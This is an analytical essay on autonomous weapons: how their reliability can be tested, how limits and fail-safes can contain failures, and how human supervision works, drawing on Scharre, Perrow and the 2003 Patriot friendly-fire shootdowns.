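Simulation is the obvious way to avoid the cost of real trials. The Army couldn't fly three million real missions, but it might well be able to simulate that many. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive testing feasible.

The main uncertainty is then the simulator's accuracy, not the number of trials. If evaluators think there is a one-in-20 chance that the simulator leaves out something important, such as the way dust scatters light, no number of successful simulated flights will remove that doubt. They can reduce it by using the simulator to predict the results of real flights and then flying them. A few hundred real flights are more useful when they test the simulator as well as the drone. Someone must also write a program to judge whether each simulated attack was correct, because no person can watch three million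 of them.

### Evidence from earlier weapons

The formula for zero failures ignores everything that engineers knew before the trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) calls this a mistake and argues that analysts should be "candid" rather than "conservative" and use all the information they have. Bayesian statistics lets them do this by starting with a prior, which is their belief about the failure rate before the test, and updating it with the results.

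For example, an earlier version of the drone might have flown 2,000 combat missions without attacking the wrong target. If evaluators judge the new version similar enough to count each old mission as half a test, they start with the equivalent of 1,000 clean flights and add 299 new ones. The 95 per cent limit on the failure rate then falls from 1 per cent to about 0.23 per cent without extra test flights.

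All of that improvement comes from the decision to count each old mission as half a test. If the new drone has a different neural network, the right fraction could be close to zero. Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two software products are. They are also sceptical of arguments from a manufacturer's record. If a company's first eight weapons all met their requirements, and evaluators know nothing else, the formula Littlewood and Strigini use gives a 90 per cent chance that the ninth will too. That is encouraging, but evaluators would still need to test the ninth.

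Prior evidence is most useful when officials write down, before they see the new results, how much they will discount it. Otherwise, a programme that is behind schedule can choose whichever discount lets its drone pass.

### Proof of parts

Formal proof avoids sampling. Engineers describe a program and a property mathematically, then prove that the program always has the property. For the drone, they might prove that its software can never move straight from searching to attacking, or never release the warhead when the navigation system reports a position outside the permitted area. A correct proof covers every case in the description, whereas tests may miss a counterexample.

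Mathematical proofs about a weapon can contain errors, and they apply to a description of the system that may not match the world. A drone proved to attack only inside its permitted area can still attack outside it if a jammer makes the navigation system report a position five kilometres from the true one, because the proof assumes the reported position is correct. Engineers also cannot prove that a neural network recognises rocket launchers, because nobody can write an exact mathematical definition of what a rocket launcher looks like through leaves.

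Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only for systems designed to suit it. The code that controls a warhead is a good candidate if it is a small, separate program, but not if it is spread through 100,000 lines of other code. Formal verification is therefore best used to ensure that a drone can't do certain forbidden things, even if its judgment is poor.

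### Safety cases

None of this evidence is enough alone, so engineers often combine it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They start with a claim, for example that the drone will attack fewer than one in 10,000 civilian vehicles on open farmland by day. They then break the claim into smaller ones, give the evidence for each and state their assumptions. British defence contractors must provide this kind of argument for software.

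The main benefit of a safety case is that a reviewer can see where the argument is weak. If all the test flights took place in summer, the test reports may never mention it, but a good safety case has to explain why the results apply in November.

Combining evidence also helps less than people tend to expect. If the simulation evidence and the flight evidence each have a 10 per cent chance of being misleading, the chance that both are misleading is 1 per cent, provided the two doubts are unrelated. It could be as high as 10 per cent if the same team chose poor decoys for both. Littlewood and Strigini thought combined evidence could support somewhat stronger claims, but not claims of ultra-high reliability.

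A safety case can also be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that mattered. In the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) said that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be very rare "are so often wrong", and added that he wasn't talking about wickedness. Reviewers should try to disprove the claims in a safety case. It is much less useful if only the people who wrote it read it closely.

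### Narrow limits on use

Officials can also reduce the amount of proof they need. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop asks whether critical software has to be so reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing its surroundings so that it doesn't. They cite guidelines for British nuclear power, under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a safer plant had to add separate protection.

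Limits on where and when a drone may attack make it easier to test the drone in the conditions it will face, since 3,000 varied flights can cover daytime farmland in one region far better than a whole country. The limits also reduce the harm from whatever failure rate remains. If the drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher and meets 50,000 civilian vehicles in a campaign, it will attack about 50. If commanders keep it away from main roads and it meets only 500, the expected number falls to 0.5, with the same software and test results.

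This reply needs the least statistical evidence, so a cautious army should start with it and widen the limits as evidence from real use builds up. It makes the drone less useful militarily, because the enemy will hide launchers wherever the drone may not go. It also depends on the drone staying inside its limits. Flights without failures over farmland are no evidence of how the drone will perform over a market town, but it may end up over one if its navigation system is jammed, or if a commander who is short of weapons sends it there on purpose.

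## Limits and fail-safes that contain a failure

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires a weapon to keep its engagements within limits of time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must terminate them or ask an operator for further input. A drone permitted to attack only over farmland, for example, would have to stop attacking or consult an operator if it strayed.

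The 2012 version of the clause mentioned only time. The 2023 version adds area but gives no figures for either, so the commander decides how tight the limits are. A commander who gives a drone six hours over a whole province can comply as fully as one who gives it ten minutes over one valley. Before formal development begins, senior reviewers must verify that the design meets the clause. Their checklist for fielding doesn't repeat this requirement, so they never have to confirm specifically that the finished weapon keeps to its limits, although the general testing requirement still applies.

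Designers can contain a failure in several ways. Many of these are fail-safes, features that bring a system to a less dangerous state when something goes wrong.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | State it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | A clock runs out | The weapon stops searching, then returns or disarms |
| Area limit | The weapon nears a boundary on its map | It turns back or disarms |
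| Target-type limit | An object doesn't match the permitted type | It holds fire and keeps searching |
| Lost-link rule | No valid signal arrives for a set time | Anything from flying home to attacking alone, depending on the rule |
| Abort | An operator sends a command, or a final check fails | It breaks off or crashes somewhere empty |
| Self-neutralisation | An abort, a timeout or a flat battery | The warhead destroys itself or can no longer go off |
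| Runtime monitor | A measurement leaves its permitted range | A simpler, trusted program takes control |
| Anti-tamper device | Someone opens the case or loads unapproved software | The weapon erases its secrets and refuses to arm |
| Deactivation | An operator switches off a function or the whole weapon | It stays off until someone reactivates it |

The directive requires anti-tamper mechanisms and clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions. It doesn't mention self-neutralisation or runtime monitors.

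### Clocks, boundaries and target types

A time limit reduces how many targets a weapon can find. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares two weapons that home in on radar signals. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can search for more than two and a half hours, so it has far more chances to find the wrong radar.

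The Army's hypothetical launcher-hunting drone flies at 40 metres a second. If its camera covers a strip two kilometres wide, it can search 720 square kilometres in two and a half hours but only 72 in 15 minutes. Limiting the search to 15 minutes would therefore cut the number of tractors it might mistake for launchers by about 90 per cent, without any change to its neural network.

An area limit fails if an enemy gives the drone a false position. A time limit is harder to defeat, provided the drone's internal clock doesn't get its time from navigation satellites. The two limits work best together, because a drone with a false position can do less damage if it has only ten minutes left to fly.

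Limits on target type are strongest when they come from the sensor. A Harpy homes in on radar signals, so it can't home in on a school bus, although it might home in on a civilian radar. A software rule that lets a drone attack only rocket launchers gives much weaker protection, because it relies on the same neural network that confuses tractors with launchers.

Designers can also list things for the weapon to avoid. The American C-RAM gun, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, automatically creates a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft. Scharre approves of combining this automatic limit with an operator who must confirm each target.

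### When the link fails

Scharre sorts responses to a lost radio link into three groups. Under a fail-safe rule, an uncrewed vehicle may attack only targets that people approved before the link failed, and it may defend itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means. Under a fail-dangerous rule, it may also use limited lethal force in self-defence. Under a fail-deadly rule, it may choose new targets on its own.

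The 2023 directive doesn't specify which rule designers should adopt. The 2012 version was more specific. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost its link, it had to be unable to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

Even without that rule, a drone that starts choosing targets when it loses its link will usually need senior review, because its autonomous mode makes it an autonomous weapon under the 2023 text. But officials may now approve such a design, which the old rule prohibited for weapons classed as semi-autonomous.

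### Stopping an attack in flight

Scharre recounts that on 17 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at what they believed was a Serbian radar and steered it using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer aborted the strike by steering the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away.

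The directive excludes weapons that an operator guides by hand, but the episode shows the requirements for an abort: someone had to notice the mistake, the link had to work, and an empty field had to be within reach. An autonomous munition would need its own way to detect the error and a stored list of places where it could crash harmlessly.

A warhead can neutralise itself by exploding at a safe height or by using a circuit to disable its fuze. Exploding leaves less for the enemy to study but drops fragments on anyone below. Disabling the fuze avoids this but leaves explosives on the ground, where a child might find them. A loitering munition could have both mechanisms, with the disabling circuit as a backup, as scattered mines do.

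### A small program to check a large one

A runtime monitor checks the drone's position, speed and operating state many times a second while complex software, including the neural network, flies the drone. The monitor is a program small enough to formally verify. If a measurement leaves the permitted range, the monitor switches control to a simple autopilot that can do only a few things, such as turn round and climb.

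American F-16 fighters have used a system of this kind since 2014, except that it backs up a pilot instead of a neural network. If the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, the software rolls it upright and pulls up.

The monitor has to act while the simple autopilot can still recover. A drone flying at 40 metres a second and banking at 30 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of about 280 metres. If it heads straight for the boundary, takes one second to react and may be wrong about its position by 50 metres, the monitor must intervene about 370 metres before the boundary. In a permitted area 700 metres wide, a drone crossing from one side to the other would have no room to search, because the margins on the two sides add up to about 740 metres.

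A monitor can easily check where a drone is and how often it has attacked. Checking whether the object below is really a launcher is harder, because it would require a second recognition program, which might make the same mistake as the first.

### Keeping the off switch out of enemy hands

An enemy can try to use any remote method of stopping a weapon. If every drone in a batch accepts commands signed with the same secret key, an enemy who copies the key from one crashed drone could order all the others to abort, or send them new targets. Anti-tamper hardware can erase the key when someone opens the case, and giving each drone a different key would limit the damage if the erasure failed.

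Scharre thinks it would be "a strange choice" to leave out the communications link to protect a weapon from hackers. Malware could still enter during maintenance, for example on a USB stick. Leaving out the link might make a hack less likely, but a successful one would be much worse because the operator couldn't take back control.

An off switch works best when a person can physically reach it. Sailors can cut the power to a gun on their own ship, and its controls don't depend on radio, whereas an operator hundreds of kilometres from a drone can act only through software. Scharre warns that one hack could both start a series of wrong attacks and block the order to stop them. A weapon that stopped responding to commands would be a problem even if it never fired, because friendly forces would have to avoid it as they would a minefield.

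President Trump's June 2026 memorandum bars companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed, as Constantin reports in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (2026). This removes the danger that a company will switch off a weapon during a battle, but it also means the military needs its own way to deactivate models, including those it didn't build and may not fully understand.

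### Weapons without a safe state

A fail-safe is useful only if the weapon has a safer state to enter. A loitering munition over farmland usually does, because it can fly away or crash in a field. The attacker then loses one munition, and perhaps an enemy launcher survives to fire again.

A gun defending a ship may have no such state. Suppose a monitor halts the gun whenever it can't rule out a friendly helicopter in the line of fire. During missile attacks, it wrongly halts the gun in one engagement out of 50, and each time a missile gets through and kills 30 sailors. Without the monitor, the gun would shoot down a helicopter with four people aboard once in every 1,000 engagements. Over 1,000 engagements, the monitor would save the four people in the helicopter but lead to the deaths of 600 sailors.

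A monitor that halts a ship's gun when it detects a fault is useful when no missiles are coming, because stopping the gun then does no harm and firing at a false radar signal could kill someone. Whether stopping is safer depends on whether the ship is under attack, and a faulty gun's radar may be wrong about that. The crew should decide in advance whether the gun stops or keeps firing by default, based on warnings that don't come from its own radar. They could also choose something between full operation and shutdown, such as a narrower firing arc.

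Hegseth applied similar reasoning to approvals for counter-drone weapons in a memo of 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapons. This is reasonable for a weapon that protects people from an attack already under way, but the argument is weaker for one that hunts for targets, because waiting an hour to attack a launcher is often less dangerous than hitting a bus by mistake.

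Standby can also be less safe than it looks, because one ordinary action can take a weapon out of it with effects the operator doesn't expect. After a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British jet during the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American crews kept their batteries in standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, one battery's computer falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready". Because it was set to fire automatically, it launched a missile that killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Scharre explains that the operator either didn't know about the automatic setting or forgot it under pressure.

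An enemy can also trigger a fail-safe on purpose. If drones fly home after ten seconds without a signal, an enemy with a cheap jammer can send home every drone in range. If the drones are instead set to choose their own targets when they lose the signal, the enemy can force them into their least supervised mode and choose where this happens. A jammer beside a town might then cause the drones to attack civilians.

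Designers should therefore ask what an enemy would gain by triggering each response. An enemy gains little by jamming a drone that goes on to attack its approved target, which is a good argument for Scharre's fail-safe rule. The rule still needs a time limit, because the target may have moved and a family car may be parked in its place. Jamming doesn't always cut communications completely. Scharre suggests that a drone could send an image of its target over a slow, jam-resistant link to someone in a nearby aircraft, who could then approve the attack.

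### Damage before anyone can stop it

Scharre's main argument is that militaries should judge an autonomous weapon by the damage it could do before a person can correct it. He calls this its damage potential. It depends on how destructive each attack is, how quickly the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long an operator needs to notice a failure and act. (Whether operators really can act in time is a question about human supervision.)

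He doesn't give a formula, but his list suggests a rough one. If a failing weapon attacks r times an hour, carries m shots and runs for t hours before an operator stops it, then:

number of wrong attacks = r × t or m, whichever is smaller

Suppose a failing drone carries six missiles and fires one every ten minutes. If an operator needs 20 minutes to understand what is happening and stop it, the drone makes two wrong attacks, but if the communication link is down, the operator can't stop it and it makes all six.

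Scharre applies the idea to four anti-radar weapons with the same targeting fault, two real and two hypothetical.

- A HARM missile can attack a wrong radar only if that radar lies within its narrow field of view during a short flight. The crew can then stop firing more missiles.
- A Harpy can also destroy only one wrong target, but it searches a much wider area, and the crew may be unable to recall others already in the air.
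- A semi-autonomous drone would ask an operator to approve every target. One missile might go astray before the operator refused further attacks.
- An autonomous drone could continue until it ran out of missiles. It might stay in the air for eight to 24 hours and roam over thousands of miles.

The autonomous drone could also start a war without malfunctioning. Nobody sends a Harpy on patrol, because it can't come back, but commanders could send a reusable drone to patrol a tense border. There it might correctly identify an enemy radar and attack it before their government had decided to fight.

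This approach focuses on the size of a failure and takes little account of how often failures happen. Suppose operators approve every attack by one kind of drone, and it makes one wrong attack in every 100 missions. An autonomous kind fails once in 1,000 missions but makes six wrong attacks each time it does. Over 10,000 missions, the first makes 100 wrong attacks and the second makes 60, so the autonomous drone does less harm overall despite its greater damage potential.

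Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but worries that a rare failure could be catastrophic. This worry is most persuasive for attacks on friendly forces and for crises, because shooting down six friendly aircraft in an hour could open a gap in the front, while losing the same six over a year would not. It is less persuasive for civilian deaths, since six separate deaths are as bad as six together. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* observes that the prospect of friendly fire at high speed gives militaries a selfish reason to keep people as a fail-safe; they have no equally selfish reason to protect civilians.

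When Scharre wrote in 2016, no country had announced plans to build fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV, the American targeting doctrine of April 2026 states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Faster weapons would increase r in the formula, and less supervision would increase t.

### When every weapon has the same fault

Militaries also have to add up the damage potential of all weapons of one type, because a single fault can make many units fail in the same way at the same time. Identical software makes such common-mode failures more likely.

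Suppose an army launches 10,000 munitions, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target. The expected number of failures is ten whether the faults are independent or shared, but the likely outcomes differ greatly between the two cases.

If the faults are independent, there is about a 96 per cent chance that between four and 16 of the 10,000 munitions will fail, and only about one chance in four million that 30 or more will. If all the munitions share one fault, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none will fail and a 0.1 per cent chance that all of them will attack the wrong targets.

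Real weapons probably fall between these extremes. In the last column below, a tenth of the failure probability comes from a shared fault and the rest from independent faults.

| | All faults independent | One shared fault | One-tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no failures | 1 in 22,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 8,000 |
| Chance that all 10,000 fail | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

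In the mixed case, the army would usually see about nine failures, much as it would with independent faults, so it could not learn from ordinary experience that it had a one-in-10,000 chance of losing control of everything. Testing can also miss a shared fault, because the condition that triggers it may never occur on the test range.

Scharre reports that the onboard computers of eight American F-22 fighters shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Engineers knew about the line, but their tests had not revealed what the software would do there.

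Backup equipment can also fail together. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, waves more than 40 feet high came over the 30-foot flood walls and disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators. All 12 were exposed to the same waves, so their failures were not independent. A calculation that assumed independence, with a 1 per cent chance of failure for each generator, would have wrongly put the chance of losing exactly 12 at less than one in a billion trillion.

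Scharre argues that people are less prone to mass failure because they make mistakes in different ways. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to misread the same situation identically. This advantage shrinks when they all rely on the same information. If one database labels a hospital as a barracks, 50 officers may approve attacks on it, each believing he has judged independently.

The Pentagon's plans make the problem more pressing. In a memo on a new drone command, Hegseth argues that cheap, precise weapons built at massive scale now threaten expensive aircraft and ships, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). Vincent reports that the command should reach its first level of readiness by 1 October 2027. An army that buys weapons in such numbers will save money by giving them all the same software.

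A military could limit the size of a failure by dividing its munitions among several separately developed programs. If one program controls 10,000 munitions and has a 0.1 per cent chance of a fault that makes them all fail, the expected number of failures is ten. With four such programs controlling 2,500 munitions each, the expected number is still ten. The chance of at least one program failing rises to about 0.4 per cent, but a failure would usually affect only 2,500 munitions. These last two figures assume that the programs don't share mistakes, and separately written programs often do.

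A cheaper method is to launch in waves. The army could send 500 munitions first and stop the operation if three or more of them attacked the wrong targets. This rule would limit a disaster caused by a shared fault to the first 500 munitions, and it would halt the operation unnecessarily only about 1.4 per cent of the time if faults were independent and occurred at the usual rate. But commanders would have to find out quickly what the first wave had hit, and the enemy would gain time to react.

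Stock exchanges use a similar rule when they halt trading after a sudden fall in prices, which they did more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Scharre points out that armies at war have no equivalent of the regulators who impose these pauses on markets, so they have to impose them on themselves.

### Whether accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are both complex, so their parts can affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene.

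His best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. The reactor shut itself down, but it still needed cooling. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, letting out a third of the cooling water. Its warning light also failed.

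All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Several of the parts that failed were there for safety, so adding a monitor, a self-destruct circuit and an anti-tamper switch to a drone could also add new ways for it to fail. For example, an anti-tamper switch set off by a hard landing might erase the keys that an operator needs to disarm the warhead.

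One of the two possible meanings of Perrow's word "inevitable" is trivial, because any event with a fixed probability becomes likely after enough repetitions, even in very simple machines.

A stronger claim is that nobody can calculate the accident rate of a complex, tightly coupled system, because its accidents come from combinations of events that nobody thought to list. Scharre quotes Perrow's conclusion that, if such systems could cause a catastrophe, we must "live and die with their risks, shut them down, or radically redesign them".

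Designers can do much to contain failures in autonomous weapons, because they can choose how tightly to couple them. If 12 drones share every identification automatically and one mistakes a tractor for a target, all 12 will make the same mistake within a second. Requiring each drone to identify the target with its own camera may limit the mistake to one drone. Requiring an operator to approve every attack loosens the coupling further, because each attack then waits for a separate decision.

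Other researchers have answered Perrow by studying organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents. Members of these high-reliability organisations are highly trained, pay constant attention to what could go wrong and learn from near misses. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is a leading example. The Navy created it after losing USS *Thresher* in 1963, and it covers design, materials, construction and testing.

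Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the 40 years after the SUBSAFE programme began, the Navy lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which the programme had not certified. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have expected to lose about 13 submarines in those 40 years, and the chance of losing one or none would have been about one in 40,000. Luck can't plausibly explain the improvement, but SUBSAFE doesn't account for all of it, because submarines had also changed greatly since 1915.

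Scharre, who tells this history in his report, doubts that militaries could copy SUBSAFE for autonomous weapons in general. American submariners are a small and unusual community, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. Militaries have been careless even with nuclear weapons. In 2007, an American B-52 bomber flew between two bases carrying six nuclear weapons that the crew didn't know about.

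There are other reasons to doubt the comparison. Submariners sail in the vessel whose safety they check, while a drone's crew may be hundreds of kilometres from the people it endangers. An enemy army would also study a drone for weak points and change its behaviour in response, a danger that the sea doesn't pose to a submarine.

SUBSAFE concentrates on the parts of a submarine that keep water out and those that bring it back to the surface if it floods, rather than trying to make every part perfect. Drone makers could do the same by tracing and inspecting the clock, the runtime monitor and the circuit that arms the warhead to a very high standard, while accepting that the neural network will sometimes be wrong. This would be harder to afford on a cheap drone, because the inspections might cost more than the drone.

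## Human supervision as a safeguard

When a weapon's own safeguards fail, a person may still be able to prevent a wrong attack. The best-known clause of the 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Department of Defense doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats said at the Geneva talks in 2018 that the term was flexible because the right level differs between weapons and between functions of the same weapon.

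### What the clause requires

Even senior officers have mistakenly thought that American policy requires a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an Army colonel in charge of counter-drone requirements who said so in 2021, and a four-star general who said much the same about attacks on people. The 2012 directive had no such rule, and the 2023 version didn't add one. The colonel's mistake could have had practical effects, since he believed the policy barred him from a use of autonomy that it allows without senior review.

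A good reason not to require a human decision for each shot is that the operator may have too little time to exercise judgment. If 20 missiles approach a ship within a minute, one sailor approving each shot has three seconds per missile. A commander who spends a day studying a stretch of sea, then activates a weapon there for an hour, may exercise far more judgment without approving any individual shot.

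The drawback is that officials can call almost any arrangement appropriate. The rules on interfaces are easier to check. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, and the display should make clear which actions the operator must take and which the weapon takes by itself. It must also give transparent feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

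The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in the weapon's capabilities and its lawful use. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limitations in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. Before the weapon is fielded, senior reviewers verify that the controls, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment.

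The Department of Defense sets no minimum time for an operator to decide, no maximum number of weapons per operator, and no share of errors that an operator must catch. Designers of operator-supervised weapons have to allow some time for a veto, but the department doesn't specify how to show that the time is enough.

### Choosing, vetoing and setting limits

People can control a weapon in three ways. They can choose each target, which officials often call being "in the loop". They can watch a weapon that chooses its own targets and veto its attacks, known as being "on the loop". Or they can set limits before activation and then leave the weapon alone.

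| Job | Failures a person can catch | Failures a person will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing each target | A wrong label on a clear picture; a lawful target that the commander wants to spare | Errors in the information behind the choice; changes after launch |
| Vetoing attacks | A weapon that strays or makes a series of slow mistakes | The first mistake in a fast attack; anything that happens while the link is down |
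| Setting limits beforehand | Foreseeable dangers, such as a school in the search area | Individual misidentifications and situations that nobody foresaw |

In the Army's hypothetical example, a drone hunts rocket launchers. An operator who chooses each target might see that a "launcher" is a tractor. If the drone chooses, an operator with a veto might also notice this, but only if he is looking at the right screen in time. A commander who set the drone's limits an hour earlier can't see the tractor, although she may have kept the drone away from farms at harvest time.

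The commander's and operator's jobs work best in combination because they fail for different reasons. The commander's limits on the weapon still apply when a jammer cuts the operator's link to it, and the operator can notice a refugee convoy that the commander didn't expect.

### A time budget for the veto

Suppose a ship has an automatic launcher that detects an incoming object 25 kilometres away and fires when it is five kilometres away. An operator can veto the shot while the object covers the 20 kilometres in between. The times below are assumed, and are fairly generous for a busy control room.

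- Detection: the radar needs two seconds to confirm the object.
- Display: a symbol appears one second later.
- Recognition: the operator takes five seconds to notice the symbol and read it.
- Decision: the operator takes ten seconds to check the object's speed, height and identity.
- Abort: the order to hold fire takes two seconds to give and carry out.

The total is 20 seconds, so the highest closing speed at which the veto works is:

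20,000 metres ÷ 20 seconds = 1,000 metres per second

That is about three times the speed of sound.

| Closing speed | Time before the launcher fires | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 250 m/s (a typical jet aircraft) | 80 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 300 m/s (a subsonic missile) | 67 seconds | 47 seconds |
| 680 m/s (twice the speed of sound) | 29 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1,000 m/s | 20 seconds | None |
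| 1,700 m/s (five times the speed of sound) | 12 seconds | The launcher fires 8 seconds too early for a veto |

A distracted operator who needs 20 more seconds can veto attacks only on objects slower than 500 metres per second. If several objects approach together at 300 metres per second and the operator checks them one after another, he has time to check only four.

If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, the operator can be left with too little time to veto the attack. Friendly aircraft are usually slower than missiles, so in principle the operator has plenty of time to save them, but only if the weapon doesn't fire first. If the computer classifies a jet as a fast missile that will arrive in 15 seconds, the weapon will fire within 15 seconds, however slowly the jet is flying.

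### The British Tornado

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires interceptor missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator authorises the attack, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an anti-missile system from the early 1970s. Safeguard's computer was meant to intercept missiles at the edge of space at the start of a nuclear war, where there was little friendly traffic to hit. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and when it entered service in 1984 the guidance was not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because they couldn't carry out the steps of intercepting a ballistic missile fast enough by hand.

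Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

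The British inquiry found many contributory causes. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The aircraft's identification system had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit didn't display. The battery could send encrypted queries but hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler system that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

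The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The ministry's figure is probably more reliable, because it comes from an inquiry into this accident, while Hawley mentions his in passing. In the ministry's account, the crew had time to question the computer's classification, but they had been trained to engage early and trust the system.

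American investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). According to the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves. A rule requiring a human decision for every shot would therefore not have saved the Tornado.

### The American F/A-18

The standby rule that followed the loss of the Tornado was meant to let someone check a target again before a launch. On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported one of them as an Iraqi missile, and the battalion's command centre made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles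 Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a military finding that these matching errors made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

They had less corroboration than they thought, because all three were using the same kind of equipment.

Accounts differ on the order that led to the death of the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post says that the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley says the officer there meant only to bring the launchers to "ready" and did not realise that the automatic setting would then fire them. His version is more convincing because his team read the inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the system. The 2023 rule that a display must show which actions the weapon will take by itself addresses this mistake.

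Hawley thinks the interceptor flew towards the false missile track, switched on its own seeker and found White's jet instead. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because he doubts the crew ever knew they had fired at an aircraft. The military took no disciplinary action.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports, citing unnamed sources, that an operator could have pressed a tab to check whether the object was flying as fast as a missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone did. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had travelled with the battalion but left before the accident.

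A battery about 100 miles further south had more time. Its screen showed the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and the crew had orders to launch, but the officers took time to examine the flight data and held their fire. The next day, 15 ballistic missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had killed White. The crew had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to shoot, but the officers no longer trusted the display and did nothing. Riggs' sources believed these were also friendly aircraft.

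If the sources are right, human vetoes prevented more shootdowns than the two that happened. The vetoes worked when the officers had time to check or had just learned to doubt the machine. Nobody can reconstruct these events precisely, because the battalion's data recorders were broken.

### Why the crews trusted the machine

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the panel counted eight certain interceptions and one probable. But it found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in training. Air-defence units couldn't share a reliable picture of the sky. And Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack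 but was a poor match for a war with 41,000 friendly flights.

Patriot's low error rate per flight helps to explain why crews trusted it too much. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. But American Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the war, so 18 per cent of them were against friendly aircraft. Enemy missiles were so rare that even a tiny error rate per flight produced a large share of wrong attacks.

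The crews also had a strong reason to fire. According to estimates in class slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a missile that got through could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the figures are 1,000 and ten, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds about 1 per cent. A crew with no time to check should then fire. But skipping the check saves no lives if ten seconds is enough to distinguish jets from missiles and the interceptor will still arrive in time.

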